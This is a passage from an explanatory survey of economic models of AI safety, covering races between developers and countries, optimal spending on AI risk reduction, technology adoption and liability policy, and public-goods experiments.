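Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but the hazard externality also matters. If Gan removes the externality first, by having each developer count all of the hazard it adds, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other because a developer that bears a third of the danger needs only a third as much reason to speed up.

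These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose to use half of their computing power for capability research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest has to be if developers race at that speed, but it can't show whether they race or how fast.

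These results depend on the inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 44% of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removal, compared with 65% in the baseline. If the risk is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes developers choose that research share. Gan's common rule is the best one for the developers themselves, and it leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete stop, so it is a poor guide to the best policy.

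### Safety requirements that leave speed free

The model does give a useful warning about rules that require safety work and say nothing about speed. Suppose that every developer has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%, because the developers respond by spending all their remaining computing power on capability research. With the same safety share and a coordinated pace, it would be 4.1%. (For this reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, not to slow the race.)

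The true offset is probably smaller, because Gan's payoffs don't include revenue from customers. A developer that spends 25% on safety and 75% on research has nothing left for its customers, and real companies need that revenue.

A developer that slows down alone doesn't achieve much either. If one developer cuts its research to the coordinated 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. This is less encouraging than the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals follow a firm that commits to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with the value of the developers' businesses, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

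The models also differ on whether having fewer developers would be safer, which matters for competition law. In Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that more firms make the race more dangerous. But in Polborn's model, a contest between two players can be the worst case, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. With α = 4, a player that makes its technology 1% stronger raises its chance of winning by one percentage point against one equal rival, but by only about a third of a point against nine. All three models imply that a single developer would have the least reason to hurry, but beyond that they differ, so a competition authority couldn't justify approving a merger on these models alone.

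### Open source as a way to slow the race

Gan finds that open source could also slow developers to the coordinated pace. In its ideal form, every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, because each developer's research brings forward everyone's arrival and adds to the common hazard in the same proportion. Each developer then makes the same trade-off between earlier arrival and greater hazard as it would under a common rule.

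Publishing capability findings turns them from club goods into public goods. Gan's model leaves out the cost of producing these findings. If the model included that cost, developers would presumably free-ride on each other's research and slow down even more. Innovation policy normally treats such free-riding as a problem, and patents exist partly to solve it, but here the slowdown would reduce the danger.

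Open source in practice falls short of the ideal. A developer that waits six months to publish keeps a six-month lead, so developers still have some reason to race. Keeping research private also gives them a reason to race, and foreign rivals can read whatever domestic developers publish. Gan's model also includes only the hazard of losing control over AI, and omits the risk that people who want to use AI for an attack could learn from published findings.

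### When rivals can hold back together

Developers in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change pace at any time and respond to each other, which makes voluntary restraint possible.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, which is racing. Meanwhile a safety threshold, standing for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good, and the risk grows with the distance. Until then, a firm's profit at each moment is

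e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, pacing means that both advance at speed g, exactly as fast as safety does. Whether this can last depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

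- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to hold the firms back. Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. Even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by slowing for a while.

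In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5), α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms level with the threshold would both be better off pacing. But if one has a small lead and its rival never slows down, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and only 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. The firms can therefore get stuck in a race that neither wants. The range of hazards in which this can happen is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits.

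Each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat, if credible, works whenever both firms would do better by pacing together than by racing together, at every level of capability they will reach. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the firms are already far above the threshold, they keep racing, because they would give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up and would still be exposed to disaster in the meantime.

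The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and AI companies often use models internally that outsiders don't know about. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a lag of L. A firm that secretly starts racing builds up a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. With a lag of one year and g = 0.5, the lead equals six months of progress at racing speed, and the rival can't close the gap if both then race. In the middle range of hazard, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, it doesn't last even with full openness. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with outside evaluators who track companies' internal research, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

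This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in their model choose a level of safety once, so knowing about a rival only helps them decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can change speed also use that knowledge to check whether the rival is still holding back.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves automatically and at no cost, so nobody can free-ride. If safety progress depended on the firms' own research, they might agree on the right speed for the current state of safety and still do too little to improve it.

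### Waiting for a rival to make the mistakes

Competition can also make firms too slow to release products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a product now and testing it for one more period. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. Because AI systems have much in common, the release also reveals something about the safety of the rival's product. A firm that releases early wins a larger market share, but one that waits can learn from its rival's mistakes.

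When the chance that the product is unsafe is fairly low, the firms tend to release too early. When the chance is higher, fewer firms release than would maximise their joint profits, because each hopes the other will go first. When it is higher still, neither releases, which is also what they would decide together. Premature release is more likely when the first mover gains a larger advantage or the products are more similar. In some cases each firm hurries only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues describe as a fear of missing out.

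The waiting is ordinary free-riding, since the first firm bears the cost of an experiment that informs both. This free-riding matters for products that a company can recall, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. After a catastrophe that ended everyone's profits, the firms would have no second period in which to use the lesson.

Choi and colleagues recommend basing liability on benefits as well as harms. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, a firm should be liable for a third of the harm it causes. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only a third of the benefit. This level of liability aligns the firms' joint interests with society's, but each firm would still want to beat the other to market. Choi and colleagues therefore also favour smaller first-mover advantages and more variety in the underlying technology. They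 see a case for direct regulation of risky releases, as in the European Union's AI Act, where governments can't bring these changes about.

### Competition between countries

Governments stand to gain military and political power from winning the AI race, and no higher authority can impose a common rule on them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium could still be in each country's own interest.

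In one model, two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad a loss of control would be. The model allows the harm from losing control to exceed the value of winning.

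If the harm from racing is low, both states race, especially when they are nearly level. If it is high enough, each prefers to pause as long as the other does, and the obstacle is a lack of trust. If it is higher still, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues argue that people see the harm as rising, and cite open letters and opinion polls. This is fairly weak evidence, since public worry doesn't show how much advantage a government would give up.

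*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter players from deploying AGI. In its model, two players decide when to deploy, the first to succeed takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both equally. That harm counts equally against waiting and deploying, so it cancels out when a player compares the two. A worse catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect a net loss.

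The two models differ on whether a country that holds back makes itself safer. The numbers from the AGI example show how much depends on this. Winning is worth 100, a catastrophe costs each country 1,000, and an AI built in a race has a 15% chance of causing one. Suppose also that the countries are equally matched, that a country that races always beats one that pauses, and that if both pause, one of them eventually wins safely. One country's expected payoffs are then:

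| | The rival pauses | The rival races, and only the winner's AI is dangerous | The rival races, and the loser's AI is dangerous too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | −150 | −150 |
| Race | −65 | −107.5 | −241 |

In the middle column, where the rival races, the risk of catastrophe is 15% whatever the country does, so racing is better by 42.5 however large the loss from a catastrophe would be. This is Tan's result. If the rival pauses, the only danger comes from the country's own decision to race, and pausing is better whenever the loss would exceed about 233. Above that threshold, each country should do whatever the other does, which is the trust problem of Roussel and colleagues.

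In the right-hand column, a country that pauses removes one of two sources of danger. If the potential harm is large enough, pausing is then the better choice even against a rival that races. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that mutual pausing becomes more likely if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause disaster.

Tan assumes that the race has begun and that the rival will keep accelerating. Tan says this is why the model differs from one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which countries can still choose whether to start racing, and cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. But Fudenberg and Koh model firms that are already competing and can still slow down when they see each other do so, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Tan's assumption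 is more reasonable if neither country can see what the other is doing.

Tan proposes liability for unsafe deployment, and prize-sharing through "windfall clauses", which commit the winner to hand over part of its gains. In the middle column of the table, an equal split of the prize would give both choices a payoff of −107.5 and remove the reason to race. Liability is less promising between countries, because it's hard to see which court could make a superpower pay. Tan also acknowledges that nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

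### Different remedies for free-riding and racing

If developers do too little safety research because they hope to use someone else's, a government can fund the research and publish the results. In a race, some of the benefit may be lost. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept to the same speed. But they speed up because the danger is smaller, so the probability falls only to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress instead reduces what firms gain by racing, because it raises the speed at which they can advance safely. The models therefore differ on how developers would respond to publicly funded safety research, but neither gives a reason not to fund it.

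Agreements also need more enforcement in a race. A contract that takes effect only when everyone signs can fund a safety study, because the study exists once the developers have paid. But a limit on development speed has to hold for years, and a developer that secretly breaks it gains a lead, so the limit needs monitoring and a response that makes cheating unprofitable. Sharing the winner's gains also reduces the incentive to cheat.

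Ending the race between developers wouldn't remove the whole externality. The developers in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's care about a catastrophe only because it would destroy their own businesses. Even if they coordinated perfectly, they would ignore everyone else's losses and might still choose a pace that the public would reject. Liability or regulation would have to make them take those losses into account.

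The right remedy for underuse of a safety measure depends on what developers lose by adopting it. A shared format for incident reports takes little time away from building better models, so public money may be enough to get developers to adopt it. But if a measure delays a release by six months, a developer may refuse it even when someone else pays, unless its competitors have to wait too.

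## Models of how much safety to pay for and which policies to use

Developers in a race spend less on safety than would be best even for themselves. To work out how much the public should spend, economists have to compare money with lives. Governments do this with the value of a statistical life, which is what a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 million. US agencies use a figure of about that size. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is about $1.2 million per life, well below $10 million, so airbags are worth the money.

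The economist Charles Jones has applied this reasoning to AI in two papers. One asks how much risk to accept for faster growth, and the other how much to spend on reducing the risk. (Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. Both papers are older than the move.)

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

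v × p ≤ g

where g is the growth rate, p is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption was about $40,000, so v is about 6. The loss from another year is then 6 × 1%, or 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, and society should start. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should never start.

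As people get richer, they value their lives more, so v rises, and society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less to well-being. Under log utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is about a third. If well-being has an upper limit, as in many standard economic models, society stops much sooner. In one such case, it stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

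Jones also works out the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking:

| What AI brings if all goes well | Nearly log utility | Bounded utility | More tightly bounded utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If well-being has an upper limit, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk of dying from AI. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

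The first model leaves out growth that would happen without advanced AI. An online essay, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, includes this growth and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and acknowledges that many would disagree. In these models, society cannot spend anything to make the AI safer.

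### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that someone will build advanced AI. If society spends a share s of its income on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption, or $10 million / $56,000, which is about 180. With a 1% risk and what Jones considers a cautious guess at effectiveness, the right-hand side is

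0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP, or roughly $1,500 per American per year.

This is a version of Samuelson's test, because it compares everyone's spending with everyone's benefit. A person deciding alone would hardly change the risk and so would spend nothing. The calculation also ignores future generations and the rest of the world, and counting either would raise the total benefit.

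Jones then builds a fuller model, in which the danger comes after ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year. This is much higher than 1.8% because spending is more effective in this model, where 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.275% at the optimum, compared with 0.01% in the rough calculation.

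| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of yearly GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

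Optimal spending on safety research doesn't always rise as the research becomes more effective. At 80% effectiveness, it is lower than in the baseline because society has already bought most of the available protection.

The best amount to spend is zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

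Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3%. The comparison makes large sums look less strange, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. The right amount to spend depends more on that than on the value of life, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the amount is. The models give good reason to spend on safety if there is useful work to fund, but they don't justify any particular percentage. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the interests of future generations.

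### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

Adopting a technology more slowly can also increase safety. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should switch to a technology that speeds up growth but may be disastrous. In their model, a disaster damages the sectors using the technology, and some of them can't switch back. The damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will come.

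In one example, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. A disaster would cost each affected sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Sectors with the least to lose should adopt the new technology first. If it grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector.

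If growth is 1.8 percentage points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly partly because a more capable technology does more damage, and partly because a short delay gives up a small part of the gains when most of them lie far in the future. But in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's benefit, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

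The 40-year figure depends heavily on how long a disaster takes to appear. If the average were 2 years instead of 20, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula would give full adoption after about 12 years. They chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and they warn that the true values are very uncertain.

Firms adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it may cause. A tax equal to the expected damage to others can correct this, so the tax has to differ from sector to sector. In the example, if a disaster in one sector would do damage worth four times the sector's output, and half of that damage would fall on outsiders, the tax would start at about 71% of the sector's output and fall to 30% after 20 years without a disaster.

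A single tax rate for all sectors slows adoption but can't change which sectors go first. This matters when the most harmful uses are also profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which may be profitable for social media companies even though it harms democracy. They suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may adopt the technology freely while the rest wait until it has a longer record. A sandbox requires less information than a separate tax for every sector, though the regulator still has to know roughly where the dangers are.

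### When delay costs more than it saves

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that they learn by using the technology. If nobody uses it, they learn nothing from a year's delay.

Consider a technology that would bring $100 billion of benefits in each of two periods. There is a 35% chance that it also does $300 billion of harm in each. Without any learning, using it loses $5 billion per period on average, so it is better to stay out. But full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and half use has a 50% chance of revealing a harm that exists. Ignoring interest, the expected totals over both periods are:

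| Use in the first period | If people can stop later | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Half | $27.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Full | $60 billion | −$10 billion |

If people can stop using the technology, they should adopt it everywhere at once, even though they expect to lose money at first. A delay would cost them $60 billion. If they can't stop, the best choice is a large pilot, at close to half of full adoption.

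Gans points out that some harms are hard to find in a laboratory because they depend on how people react, as with a new social media algorithm. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. The argument doesn't extend to a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to learn from it. It also works badly for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it run) anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

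In practice people learn in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both and conclude that regulators should cap how much a technology can grow in each period and revise the cap as evidence comes in. Of all the policies they consider, this one gives the best guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about harm. A company that privately discovers a danger can still go slower than the cap. They also find that a regulator will still want to follow this policy later, so it doesn't depend on a promise that officials may regret. But they assume that the regulator can see how far the technology has grown and enforce the cap.

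Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that a tax can't achieve the best outcome when developers disagree about the danger and the regulator can't see what each one believes. They propose that the regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a limited trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system.

Waiting may also be worth less than expected, since its value depends on how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises a monthly risk limit close to 1% and a delay of at most 12 months. In this scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. Closing that gap would take 17 of the 30 months available for development, even if all computing power went to safety research. If safety research is less than 57% as productive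 as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance whether to exceed the risk limit or extend the delay if research falls short.

### Why business customers pay for safety

Developers also have some reason to invest in safety even without regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to one AI model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Such accidents can lead to fines or damage an agency's reputation, so an agency will pay more for a safer model. The developer therefore gains from safety even if nobody blames it for accidents.

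The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business can then add its own safety training before the businesses compete for customers.

A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, so each business has a stronger reason to invest in safety than all of them would have as a group. With five businesses whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a business gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its own accident costs as it would if all five cut theirs together. The extra investment is a waste for the industry, but it may still benefit the public, whose own losses from accidents are left out of Tsoy's main measures.

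Adding competitors doesn't always improve safety, though. With five businesses instead of two, each sells less and gains about a third less from reducing accidents, so it invests less in safety. The developer has more reason to invest as its number of customers grows, because one improvement to its model helps all of them. With enough customers, the developer does all of the safety training.

The developer may still do too little safety work. This work is a club good for its customers, who together would be willing to pay for more of it. But each customer negotiates alone, and the developer gets only part of what an improvement is worth to them.

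Tsoy compares several ways to get more safety:

| Policy | Effect on safety | Effect on profits and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of the developer's model against a minimum standard | Rises or stays the same | A moderate standard can raise the industry's profits, but a strict one may drive the developer out |
| Audits of the businesses' finished products | Rises if the standard exceeds what they would choose anyway | Mixed at first. Under a strict standard, businesses may stop using AI |
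| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Profits fall, and adoption may slow |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if they go to the right party | Profits rise, but the public pays |

Businesses do less safety training when the developer does more. As long as businesses still do some themselves, a modest subsidy to the developer mostly replaces work they would have done, so the money does more good if it goes to the businesses. Once the developer does all the safety training, the subsidy should go to the developer.

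In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one developer and one business, a weak safety rule can make AI less safe. Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes the difference to how the two models treat safety costs, competition and bargaining. Neither model has been compared with real markets, so the disagreement is a reason to be careful with weak standards.

Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. We can therefore expect the market to reduce accidents that embarrass a travel agency. It will do much less to stop AI from helping attackers, because that harms people who are not customers of either company.

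### Matching the policy to the good

No single policy suits every AI safety measure, because they fail to get funded for different reasons.

| What is undersupplied | Suitable policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A research breakthrough (best-shot) | Grants | The funder may pay for work that would have happened anyway |
| | Public laboratories | They may lack the most capable models and the staff who know them |
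| | Prizes | Someone has to define success in advance |
| Protection that depends on the worst performer (weakest-link) | Minimum standards, with technical aid | Developers outside the jurisdiction can ignore the standard, and aid can reward neglect |
| Care about harm to others (externality) | Liability | A company can't pay for a catastrophe |
| | Taxes | The regulator has to estimate the danger |
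| Use of existing knowledge | Open licences | They don't pay for new knowledge, and attackers can read it too |
| Shared reports, tests or tools (club) | Access only for those who follow the rules | The most careless developers may stay out |

If research fails, the funder bears the cost under a grant, while the researcher bears it under a prize. Prizes are therefore better when many people might have the answer and the funder can't tell who, but only if success is easy to recognise. Some safety benchmark scores closely follow capability, so a prize for the top score could end up paying for a bigger model.

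Weakest-link goods need both standards and aid. A small developer that can't afford good safeguards may break a strict rule or move abroad, while a rule lenient enough for it to meet easily may protect nobody. Giving the developer working safeguards solves this problem, and costs little when they are software that someone else has already written.

Liability works well for ordinary accidents but badly for the largest ones. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of doing $1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion and it wouldn't spend $2 billion to remove the danger. A tax avoids this problem because the company pays before anything goes wrong.

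Jones ends the second paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. The tax would be fairly easy to collect and would pay for a public good. But it would fall equally on dangerous training runs, harmless services and safety research itself, much like Acemoglu and Lensman's uniform tax.

Conditional access suits club goods. For example, developers could read each other's incident reports only if they file their own. This stops them from reading without reporting, and it needs no public money. It is less useful when the danger comes from developers who would rather forgo the reports than file their own. A club of leading developers could also use its rules to shut out new competitors, which is a matter for competition law.

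Testing is a different case, because skilled testers are a private good that companies can buy. Gans discusses a proposal by Hadfield and Clark (2023) for governments to set the required outcomes and license private regulators to check that AI companies achieve them. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators. Companies might choose the most lenient one, so the government would also have to oversee the regulators.

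### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Governments can also try to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. This approach, called differential technology development, is associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

If AI could help design a deadly virus four years from now, but a reliable system for detecting outbreaks were six years away, the world would be exposed for two years. With a 5% risk of catastrophe in each of those years, the total risk would be almost 10%. Getting the detection system a year earlier or delaying the dangerous ability by a year would cut the risk to 5%, and doing both would remove it, even though the world would end up with the same two technologies in each case.

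Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models what such a shift might achieve for a single regulated developer, using the same 18-month takeoff as in the racing model. Extra computing power for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. In one version, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and safety research gets more of its extra computing power early on. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and no new capability is delayed. A starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. Early safety research helps most because its findings protect against every later model.

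Taking the computing power from capability research also gives safety research more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that capability research is the better source when it uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing power. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so slowing its research may be the better option.

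These results don't hold in a race, where a safety quota alone does little because developers make up for it by speeding up. A government can still change the order of development through its own research funding. Gans suggests funding kinds of AI that the market neglects, so that there is an alternative if the dominant kind proves harmful. Nuclear power shows why this might matter, since military needs shaped the early choice of reactor and later designers found it hard to switch to another type.

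The main difficulty is telling protective research from dangerous research, since some work, such as interpretability, is both. In Gan's model, spillovers between the two make it much harder to choose a good fixed rule in advance. The safest candidates for early funding are therefore technologies that do little to advance AI, such as outbreak detection, and safety tools that are easy to separate from AI capabilities.

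### Does a duty to share discourage investment?

If safety findings are most useful when everyone has them, governments could require developers to share them. The objection is that developers would then stop looking for them, as inventors might without patents.

The earlier example of a safety study shows how much the objection matters. The study costs $10 million and saves each of five developers $4 million if they all have it. Now add that a developer who keeps the results secret can advertise a safer product and win $8 million of business from the other four. Counting only the five developers:

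| Rule | Does a developer do the study? | Total gain of the five, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| It may keep the results secret | Yes, for a profit of $2 million | −$6 million |
| It has to share them | No, since it would lose $6 million | $0 |
| It has to share them and gets $7 million of public money | Yes, for a profit of $1 million | $17 million, or $10 million after subtracting the public money |

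The objection is right about the second row, because a duty to share results without any reward ends the research. But secrecy is a poor alternative here, since most of the secret study's profit comes from the other developers and four of the five models are no safer. Public money can replace that profit and let everyone have the results. This also benefits bystanders, whom the table leaves out.

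The objection is weaker where developers gain nothing from secrecy. A developer can't charge for a safeguard that protects only bystanders, so it loses little by having to share it. The objection is also weaker for incident reports, because the accident has already happened and the developer needs no reward for discovering it. Even so, a duty to report could discourage a developer from looking closely at its own failures, unless reporting them also reduces the penalty.

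Public rewards are hardest to set for findings that also make models more capable. By publishing such a finding, a developer would help its rivals build more capable models as well as safer ones, so it would want much more than $7 million. It also knows better than the government what the finding is worth. In such cases, governments may find it cheaper to fund the research from the start and require publication, though they could then free-ride on each other's grants.

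## Experiments on public goods and technology races

The models so far assume that people, companies and governments work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Economists test this assumption by having people play simplified versions of the problem for real money.

### Paying for a public good and punishing free-riders

In the standard public-goods game, as played in Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), four players get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared project. Each player's earnings are

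20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

Each token contributed to the project returns 1.6 tokens to the group, but only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four players contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends up with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

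Purely selfish players would contribute nothing, but in 12 earlier experiments of this kind, players contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens on average at the beginning. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing. Fehr and Gächter think that many people are willing to contribute as long as others do, but stop when they see some players free-riding because they have no other way to punish them.

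Fehr and Gächter therefore gave players another way to hit back. After each round, players saw what everyone in their group had contributed and could pay to punish each other. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. Further points cost more, up to 30 tokens for ten. The 112 students who took part played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some in fixed groups and some in groups that changed every round:

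| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changing groups, with punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed groups, with punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last round in fixed groups, 53% of players contributed nothing when punishment wasn't possible, while 82.5% of the same people contributed everything when it was. Players punished free-riders even when they were very unlikely to meet them again, so they weren't doing it only to be treated better later. In fixed groups, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cut their earnings for the round by about two thirds.

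Seeing who free-rides wasn't enough. In two extra sessions, players could see each person's contribution but couldn't punish anyone, and they contributed no more than players who saw only the total. Publishing which AI developers neglect safety research may likewise achieve little unless somebody can respond. (Companies do have names and reputations, though, while these players were anonymous.)

### Games in which a group can lose everything

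In the standard game, every token contributed benefits the group. Preventing a catastrophe may instead require a minimum total effort, with anything less wasted. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) modelled this in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* with a game for six players, who started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it didn't, they lost the rest with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

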